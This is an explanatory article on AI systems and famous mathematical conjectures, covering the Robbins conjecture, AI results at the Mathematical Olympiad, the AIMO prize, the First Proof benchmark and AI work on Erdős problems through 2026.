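# AI and the proof of famous open conjectures in mathematics

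## What it means for a machine to settle a famous conjecture

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed, and that many people may believe, but that nobody has proved or disproved. No AI system had settled a major named conjecture at the start of 2026, but several had been settled by the end of November. In May, OpenAI published an AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question open since 1946. The Decoder reported in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered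 while working with Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Few people expected this even the winter before. Early in the year, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems", a fair description at the time. By 2 December, djbinder (2026) had counted, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved within a few months.

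### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

Around 1640 Pierre de Fermat considered the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, the first five of the form 2^(2^n) + 1. All five are prime, meaning that each is greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. Fermat conjectured that the infinitely many later numbers of this form are all prime too. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the sixth, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. This is a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general claim, and anyone can check it by hand.

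A proof has to cover all the cases at once. It starts from accepted assumptions and earlier theorems and reaches the claim through steps that each follow from what came before. Euclid's argument that the primes never run out is a short example. For any whole number n, multiplying together all the numbers from 1 to n and adding 1 gives a result with some prime factor p. If p were no larger than n, it would divide the product, so dividing the result by p would leave a remainder of 1, and p would not be a factor. So p is larger than n. Since n can be any whole number, there is always a larger prime, which no list of primes, however long, could have shown.

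### What makes a conjecture famous

Famous conjectures have no official definition, but mathematicians usually have in mind a mixture of age, a name, a history of failed attempts, other results that depend on the answer, and sometimes a prize. The Riemann hypothesis has all of these. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and David Hilbert included it in the list of 23 problems he discussed in Paris in 1900. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, and that it has implications across number theory and beyond.

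A conjecture can be old and carry a famous name and still be obscure. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 questions, which a public website now catalogues, and some had been open for half a century when people began trying language models on them. They range from minor curiosities to central problems of their fields. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most are individual problems whose solutions need not have any broader implications. Solutions to the obscure ones often go unnoticed, whether a person or a machine finds them.

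The seven Millennium Prize Problems are the nearest thing to an agreed list of famous problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* gives their history. The institute announced them in Paris on 24 May 2000 and set aside $1 million for the solution of each. Its scientific advisory board chose them after consulting experts around the world, and looked for classic questions that had gone unsolved for many years.

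| Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | An elliptic curve is the curve of a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables. Does counting its points in the arithmetic of remainders, one prime at a time, determine how large its supply of rational points is? |
| Hodge conjecture | How much of the shape of the solution set of a system of algebraic equations can further algebraic equations define? |
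| Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness | Do the equations for the flow of water and air always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or can a solution break down? |
| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly find an answer to every problem for which it can quickly check a proposed answer? |
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a closed three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, is that space a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending? |
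| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which control how far the primes stray from their average distribution, have real part 1/2? |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Do the quantum versions of the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics exist as rigorous mathematics, with a lowest mass above zero? |

When 2026 began, only one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, whose proof Grigori Perelman had posted in 2002 and 2003. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute distinguished the seven problems from "arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords". It expected real progress on any of them to require new methods that would also be useful well outside the problem itself. On this view, much of a problem's fame comes from what people expect to learn by solving it.

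### How a language model writes a proof, and what a proof assistant adds

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and writes its reasoning and answers in words or code. It produces its output in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. Given a conjecture, a current model typically first writes out long working, where it tries special cases, recalls theorems, proposes intermediate claims and drops the ones that fail. It then writes up whatever argument remains.

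Nothing in this procedure guarantees that each line follows from the one above it. A wrong proof can use the same vocabulary as a correct one and sound just as competent. This problem was clear in early 2026, when eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems to prove ten results that the group had proved but not yet published. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the eleven, told Scientific American that a model would come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the proofs in circulation and judged them largely bogus, though he thought a few might be correct. Models have improved a great deal since then, but someone still needs to check a proof written in prose.

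Experts can check a proof by reading it. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, can also do this. Anthropic used both methods in August 2026, when an unreleased version of Claude proved a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians validated Claude's paper, and Claude also produced a version of the proof that a computer could verify.

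Almost all the results that matter here went through one proof assistant, Lean. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version in 2013, as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct. There are others, among them Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, but according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* none is as widely used. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have vetted, and most Lean proofs build on it. Here is Euclid's theorem as a Lean statement:

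```
theorem primes_never_run_out (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces n, which may be any of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the second line, ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The theorem is that for every n there is a prime p at least as large as n. These two lines only state the theorem, and a proof has to follow them. Lean passes the proof to its kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the small trusted component that must check every proof before it counts. The kernel rejects the proof if a step is missing or does not follow.

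Formal verification lets mathematicians trust a proof without relying on reputation. No mathematician can check every result that new work depends on, so in practice they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. If a proof assistant's kernel has accepted a proof, they can build on it wherever it came from, even if no one has read it.

A person must still check that the formal statement says what was intended. If "n ≤ p ∧" were left out of the example above, the theorem would assert only that some prime exists, and the kernel would accept a proof that gave the number 2 as an example. Lean will also certify theorems of no interest, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out in the Simons Foundation article that a journal judges whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only correctness.

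Formalization, the translation of a proof into a language a computer can check, such as Lean, used to take teams of volunteers months or years. AI systems now write the Lean code, and the order of work has begun to change. Lance Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (September 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

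### Four conditions in one phrase

The phrase "AI proved a famous conjecture" therefore runs together several claims that need different evidence:

1. The problem was famous, and it was still open.
2. The proof is correct.
3. The machine supplied the decisive ideas.
4. Mathematicians accept the result and understand it.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is still open. In many of the early AI successes on Erdős problems, the AI found that someone had already published a solution, in one case in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Whether a proof is correct is now the easiest of these questions to settle, provided that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Credit for the ideas is a matter of degree, because a person may choose the problem, reduce it to a simpler one, suggest a method, or simply tell the model to try again, and no program measures how much each of these contributed.

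Accepting a proof used to require understanding it, because the only way to be convinced was to follow it. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote its prize rules on that assumption. It will consider a solution only after publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, so a result first announced in September 2026 could not win a prize before September 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which followed the Riemann proof, the institute conceded that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but it stood by their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

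With the Riemann hypothesis, acceptance has come before understanding. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a prediction in *Quanta Magazine* that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The fourth condition may therefore have to be split in two.

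### The Robbins conjecture

An older case shows how far the conditions can come apart. In 1933 the American mathematician E. V. Huntington published a short set of equations from which all the laws of Boolean algebra follow. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the main one in Huntington's set:

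```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

If + means "or" and n means "not", the left side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is true exactly when x is. So every Boolean algebra satisfies the equation. The hard question was whether every system that satisfies it, and in which the order and grouping of a sum make no difference, must be a Boolean algebra.

Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many students and colleagues. According to *Robbins equation*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, people made many attempts between 1980 and 1996, with and without computers. Steve Winker made the most progress. He proved by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that a system obeying Robbins's equations is Boolean if it contains a pair of elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). It remained to show that such a pair always exists.

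William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave that task to a program called EQP and described the run in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996). EQP started from the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and combined equations to derive new ones. It reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on a single processor, using about 30 megabytes of memory.

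Most of the ingenuity went into keeping the search small. Because the order and grouping of a sum do not matter, two expressions can match in an enormous number of ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which can be done in 1,044,569 ways. A restriction built into EQP cut these to 139, but it also meant that the program could in theory miss a proof that exists.

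Nobody seriously doubted the result. McCune considered proofs found by programs always questionable, so he used EQP's proof to guide a second program, Otter, to a fully detailed proof of the same theorem. A third, very simple program then checked Otter's proof. People could also verify the proof themselves, since it was only fifteen lines long, as Beeson notes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*.

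The machine's share was large too, though not total. McCune knew what to look for from Winker's reduction, and he chose the search settings. But EQP found the step that had defeated everyone, and by 1996 programs had proved Winker's lemmas as well. It is debatable whether eight days of combining equations should be called "ideas". The *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page, said the proof would have been called creative if a human had found it. By contrast, the 1976 proof of the far better known four colour theorem usually counts as computation, because mathematicians had already reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them.

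The Robbins conjecture was famous only in some respects. It was some sixty years old, it had a name, and good mathematicians had failed to prove it, but it carried no great prize and hardly anything depended on it. In *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, Argonne National Laboratory listed a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, but knew of no practical ones. Beeson also reports that some people questioned whether anyone had ever given the problem their best effort, although none of these critics could produce a proof. EQP's proof could not answer that kind of doubt, because a proof can be correct whether or not the problem mattered before it was solved. Beeson admired the result, yet still wrote in the early 2000s that the day a computer would produce "a five hundred page proof that answers a famous open question" was not imminent.

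## Contest problems, the open-model prize and other tests with known answers

When McCune started EQP on the Robbins conjecture, he did not know whether a proof existed. Most tests of mathematical AI instead use problems already solved, so that examiners can grade answers against known solutions and compare systems. For several years the usual target was a contest for school students.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

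The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) dates from 1959. Countries send teams of six students, all under 20, who work individually on six problems over two consecutive days, in one four-and-a-half-hour session each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Students must write out proofs, and a correct final number alone is not enough. Experts known as coordinators settle the marks. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, they can quickly grade a clean proof that follows the expected approach, but with a messy or unusual one they have to work out whether it is valid, how large any gap is and how much credit it deserves.

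Medal boundaries change from year to year. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, gold required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One British student won gold with exactly 29 points, earning full marks on four problems, one point on Problem 6 and none on Problem 3.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 finished one point short of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved four of the six problems but took two to three days, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. That translation was no longer necessary a year later. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 points with a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Both solved five problems perfectly. About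 a tenth of the human contestants won gold that year.

Only Google had entered officially, and IMO coordinators graded and certified its proofs. OpenAI ran its model on the same problems under the students' time limit, without internet access or other tools, and three former IMO medallists graded the results, as members of a Lean forum noted in Jiang's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025). OpenAI's model did not solve Problem 6. OpenAI announced its score right after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that the IMO's board had asked all the laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. The dispute concerned certification and manners more than mathematics, since both companies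 published their proofs.

In 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores within days of the IMO. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* identified them as Huawei, with a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, with a model called dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and had prohibited human intervention during the test. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to answer within a set time.

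Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. These were private runs with no official grading. A less impressive entry by the chip company NVIDIA shows how much that matters.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's system scored 30 points from official IMO graders, one above the gold boundary. The system used Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run). The team ran it in a harness, a program that runs a model many times and selects among its answers. For each problem, three versions of the model wrote a total of 384 attempted proofs under different instructions, such as to prove lemmas first or to look for counterexamples.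 Two of the versions then judged each proof eight times apiece, and the harness accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all sixteen times. If no proof passed, the models used the criticisms to revise the best ones, making 192 new attempts per round for up to eight rounds. Each finalist was then judged another 48 times to decide which proof to submit.

The official graders gave full marks to four of the proofs but only one point each to the attempts at Problems 3 and 6, so the marks were almost the same as the British student's. NVIDIA's own verifiers and a separate jury of models that the team consulted afterwards both put the total at about 32. Both gave more credit than the official graders did for Problems 3 and 6, and the team suspects that model-based graders share a blind spot. Problems like these two separate a bare gold from a perfect score of 42, so a 42 from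 automated grading or a hurried reader is weaker evidence than a 42 from the coordinators.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
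| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Company announcement |
| 2026 | Four systems run by Deedy Das | 42 each | Private runs |

With so many systems scoring at or near the top, it is hard to doubt that the best models of 2026 could do Olympiad mathematics, and the contest was no longer a useful way to tell them apart.

### The $5 million prize for an open model

When OpenAI and Google announced their 2025 scores, nobody outside the companies could run the models behind them. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize aims to make the same ability publicly available. The trading firm XTX Markets backs the $10 million fund, which opened in November 2023, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao sit on its advisory committee. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, a grand prize of $5 million goes to the first AI model to perform at the standard of an IMO gold medal in an AIMO-approved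 competition. The model must take the problems as students see them and write solutions that an expert panel can grade. Its makers must also have followed the fund's rules on public sharing by the time of the award. The prize is not formally part of the IMO.

Smaller progress prizes leading up to this one are awarded through contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The contests use sets of 50 problems with whole-number answers, so a computer can mark them. The AIMO Prize rules for the first contest, in 2024, required winners to publish their code, method, data and model parameters. Most of the $1.048 million pool was reserved for a team that scored at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and private leaderboards, and would roll over to the next year if no team did.

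No team came close in 2024, when Team Numina won $131,072 with 29 correct answers, ahead of more than a thousand other teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). A team from NVIDIA won the second contest with 34. Its model had five hours on four L4 processors, or 20 processor-hours, for all 50 problems, as NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes. Igor Gitman, a member of that team, later worked on the company's IMO entry, which used about 4,800 processor-hours on far more powerful hardware for six problems. The tasks differ, since writing proofs is harder than finding numbers, but the comparison gives an idea of how tight the Kaggle limits were.

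The third contest allowed larger models, up to roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. By 1 December 2025 the leading score was 38 out of 50, and a prize of $1,589,248 was available to a team that reached 47, according to a post in the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on lessons from the contest, cites a shared program whose title claimed a score of 44. More than 4,000 teams took part. Prize money awarded that year came to over $2.5 million, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

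Whole-number answers are easy to mark, but a model can reach the right one by a method that would fail on a slightly different problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a geometry problem from the second contest with blanks in place of the side lengths. In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle B meets side AC at X. Y is the other point on the circle through A, B and X that is the same distance from C as X. The line XY meets BC at E, and the task is to find BE.

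Suppose that BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39. The angle bisector theorem gives CX = 126 × 108/147 = 648/7. Multiplying CX by CA gives 11,664, which is exactly 108², and this means that the line CB only touches the circle, at B. The rest is then short:

```
BE² = CE² − CX²,  with CE = 108 − BE
BE  = (108² − CX²) / 216 = 702/49
```

If AB is 40 instead of 39, the line cuts the circle at a second point and the shortcut gives a wrong answer, although a slightly longer calculation still works. Štefánik and colleagues generate such variants automatically and report that the variants can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2 and a version of Gemini Pro, both now old. The example also shows how carefully contest writers can choose a problem's numbers to allow a neat solution.

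The grand prize appears to have still been unclaimed in December 2026. It was open under the organisers' terms as they stood in November 2025. In June 2026 the organisers were launching another contest for open models, and NII's programme for July 2026 lists some of that year's AIMO winners but none for the grand prize. This evidence is indirect and ends in the summer, though a later $5 million award would probably have made the news.

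DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems in November 2025, and Das reported a perfect score in July 2026 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is also open-weight. Nobody had collected the grand prize, however, mostly because of its terms. The money goes to a model that enters an approved competition, and running a model on published IMO problems does not count as entering one. AIMO ran the Kaggle contests itself, but they required numerical answers, while the grand prize requires written solutions, and they capped the size of the models. The June 2026 contest did have six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. However, according to AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (2026), it admitted only models built on three fully open families, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, so DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models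 could not take part.

The sharing rules are a further obstacle. If the grand prize has the same requirements as the first progress prize, entrants must publish their data and code as well as their model's parameters. Xiaohongshu, for example, promised to open-source dots-note-3.0, the model behind its perfect score, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) pointed out that the company had used an internal harness, with tools for evaluating and improving proofs, around a branch of the model it later released. Downloading the released model therefore does not provide the full system used in the exam.

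NVIDIA's entry comes closest to what the prize was meant to produce. It earned an officially graded gold-level score, and the company released the model, training data, code and submitted proofs. AIMO's published terms still leave open whether the IMO would count as an approved competition.

### First Proof

Olympiad problems are hard, but they are written for competitions and draw on school mathematics. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses questions that came up in their own work. They have proofs but have not published them, so a model cannot have seen the proofs in its training data or find them online.

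The first batch, a challenge that eleven mathematicians set in early 2026, was more an open invitation than a controlled test. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", and that its process was not as clean as a proper evaluation would need. A success rate obtained this way depends partly on how well people chose among the attempts.

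The organisers ran a stricter second batch and published the results in June. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Nature*) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10. First Proof's own later comparison implies that the best system scored 7. The higher score may count correctness alone, since the referees also assess how well a proof is written and whether it credits earlier work.

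The third batch, in October 2026, was the most carefully designed. Mathematicians from many fields submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, and after a first round of refereeing the organisers chose ten. They ran the systems themselves between 2 and 5 October. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per question, with no human input. Thirty experts then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymised solutions. For the first time, systems lost points for wrong answers, to encourage them to submit nothing when they had no proof.

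First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five participating systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran without an elaborate harness. Anthropic provided a harness called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, which left some of the problems unanswered. ProofCouncil, from an academic team, combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while MerLean used two OpenAI models. Humanize ran on Kimi K3 and was the first open-weight entrant. OpenAI and Anthropic had both donated to the foundation behind the test, on the sole condition that the money be used for science and outreach. The referees did not know whose proofs they were reading.

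| System | Correct in batch 2 | Cost | Correct in batch 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | $3,200 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |
| Humanize with Kimi K3 | did not take part | | 0 | about $2,000 |

The batch 3 figures are from First Proof (2026), and the batch 2 scores are derived from its statement that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each improved by two problems. Together, the five systems solved all ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own cost about $5 per correct proof. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra but cost about $1,850 more. The organisers worry that access to computing power may become a barrier in basic research.

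The writing was weaker than the mathematics. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Such faults make it harder to learn from a proof or to tell how much of it is new.

Every solution from the open-weight system contained major errors. The reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind the frontier on this kind of work. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about four months across general AI benchmarks.

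*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a harness of the same name with which Kimi K3 earned full marks on the 2026 IMO problems and on that year's informatics and physics Olympiads. The paper concludes that with this harness an open model can match closed ones. It also reports that the harness solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university contest, with Lean checking every proof. The gap between open and closed models had nearly disappeared on contest problems, but on First Proof's ten research problems Kimi K3 had no correct answers, while ProofCouncil had nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own had seven.

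Humanize with Kimi K3 was only one pairing of harness and model, though. The same model can perform very differently in another harness, so a different team might have got better results with Kimi K3. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

### Problems that are known to have a solution

The person who sets a contest problem already has a solution, and students must be able to find one within a few hours using methods they have learned. First Proof's problems come with a looser guarantee that a proof exists and fits on 12 pages. But an open conjecture may be false, and even if it is true, its shortest proof may run to hundreds of pages or need a theory that nobody has developed.

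A failed search is easier to interpret when a solution is known to exist. NVIDIA's harness made no further progress on Problem 6 before the contest deadline, but the team let it keep running, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a better attempt, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. Continuing was reasonable because the problem was known to have a full solution. With an open conjecture, the same lack of progress could mean that the search needs a little more time, that the method is hopeless, or that no proof exists. A solver also has to divide its effort between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, whereas a contest problem that begins "prove that" needs only a proof.

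The difference is larger for old conjectures. If a conjecture has been open for fifty years and good mathematicians have worked on it, they have probably tried the standard methods. An unpublished lemma from someone's current project has not had years of failed attempts, and its author did find a proof. So even if a system solved all ten First Proof problems, we could not infer how it would do on the Riemann hypothesis.

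Low scores don't reliably show whether AI can settle a conjecture either. A few weeks after OpenAI published the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, *Nature* reported in June 2026 that humans had outperformed AI. Both results can be true because a benchmark measures how often a system solves a fixed list of problems, with limited time and one attempt at each. To settle a conjecture, a company needs to succeed only once, and it may use an unreleased model, choose among hundreds of problems and try as often as it can afford.

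First Proof does establish that by October 2026 a publicly available model could write correct proofs of research-level statements most of the time, for a few dollars each. At that price it makes sense to try a model on every open problem that might have a short, overlooked proof. Nobody can tell in advance how many of them do, and the catalogue of Erdős problems was an obvious place to look.

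## The Erdős problems, 2025 and 2026

Paul Erdős posed his questions in more than 1,000 papers and many letters. He often offered cash prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending on how important or difficult he thought the problem was. Nobody had collected the questions in one place until early 2023, when Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a list for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put it online with a couple of hundred entries, thinking that perhaps nobody else would use it. By the end of August 2026, the list held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

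Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" without much help from AI, some of them because somebody had found an old proof. Bloom then added a comment section, which drew in amateurs as well as professionals. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted his progress on Problem 1102 there in November 2025. Terence Tao thought he had found a flaw in the argument, but after a quick exchange he conceded that it worked.

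The catalogue suited language models well. Most entries are short enough to paste into a chatbot, and most belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where models have done better than in other fields. The problems vary widely in difficulty. Problem 3 is to determine whether every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences, and this is still one of the central questions of its field. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

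An "open" label on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one, according to a rule of thumb cited in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). It does not mean that anybody has tried to solve the problem.

### October 2025: solved, but by whom?

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and Scientific American reported that ChatGPT helped them find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

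According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found answers to all ten that were already in print.

By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the catalogue's solved column, mainly by searching the literature for forgotten proofs. This is useful, but finding a proof shows that the website was out of date and is little evidence that the model could have proved the result itself. Anyone can check a reference by looking it up, whereas a new proof requires somebody to check the argument and then establish that nobody published it before. A search that finds nothing can't fully rule out an earlier publication.

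Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, on Christmas morning, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. It was the second time this had happened to Barreto, and he asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

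### Problem 728

On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The problem concerns factorials, where n! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a! × b! always divides n!. Erdős wanted to know what can happen when a + b is somewhat larger than n, if the right-hand side gets an extra factor to compensate:

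```
a! b!  divides  n! (a + b − n)!
```

The question is whether there are infinitely many cases in which a and b are both at least some fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. As literally stated, the question is trivial, because the two sides are equal whenever a = n. The resulting theorem excludes this case by also requiring a and b to be below a fixed fraction of n, and it requires the excess to be at most a constant multiple of log n.

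The argument starts by choosing n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, so that the excess is k. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways of choosing y things from x. Dividing the right side by the left gives

```
(2m)! k! / (m! (m + k)!)  =  C(2m, m) / C(m + k, k)
```

so it is enough to find an m for which C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). For m = 5 and k = 2 these numbers are 21 and 252. Since 252 = 12 × 21, the product 5! × 7! does divide 10! × 2!. The hard part is to do this for infinitely many m while k grows like log m.

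One number divides another if no prime appears more often in the first number's factorization than in the second's, so the proof can check each prime separately. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that a prime p divides C(2m, m) exactly as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in base 2, and adding it to itself produces two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 4 but not by 8.

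For a typical m, about half the digits produce a carry, so C(2m, m) is divisible by a high power of each small prime p. The power of p dividing C(m + k, k) is no higher than the highest power dividing any one of the k numbers from m + 1 to m + k, and k is small. C(m + k, k) can therefore have more factors of p than C(2m, m) only if doubling m produces unusually few carries or one of those k numbers is divisible by a very high power of p.

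Primes above 2k never cause a failure. If such a prime p divides one of the k numbers j times, the last j digits of m in base p are all large enough to carry, which supplies the j factors needed. For the few primes up to 2k, the proof shows by counting that only a small minority of the values of m between M and 2M fail at one or more of them. Every other m in the range is a solution, and since M can be as large as one likes, there are infinitely many solutions.

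Barreto used Aristotle, a system made by the start-up Harmonic, to produce a formal version of the proof for Lean to check. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and regular on the site, then had ChatGPT turn the formal proof back into ordinary mathematical prose. People chose the problem and wrote the prompts. When the pair told GPT-5.2 that nobody knew the answer, it made little progress, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was.

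The proof's originality is more doubtful than its correctness. Carl Pomerance had used similar methods to study the divisors of C(2m, m), and Feng and colleagues, including Barreto, judge that the solutions to 728 and two related problems appear inspired by his work. Barreto also stresses how closely the arguments follow earlier human ones. Still, no one had combined those arguments to answer this question, so the result is new in the way that much routine research is. Pomerance later explored the problems further in his own paper.

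Later in January, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a proof for Problem 281. The Decoder quoted Tao as calling the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The answer turned out to follow from existing literature, though Tao found the proof rather different from earlier ones. Feng and colleagues list 281 among the problems whose solutions proved redundant after people had announced them as new.

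### Counting the failures

Barreto and Price's successes came from batches in which most problems yielded no result. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires choosing the problems in advance and reporting on all of them.

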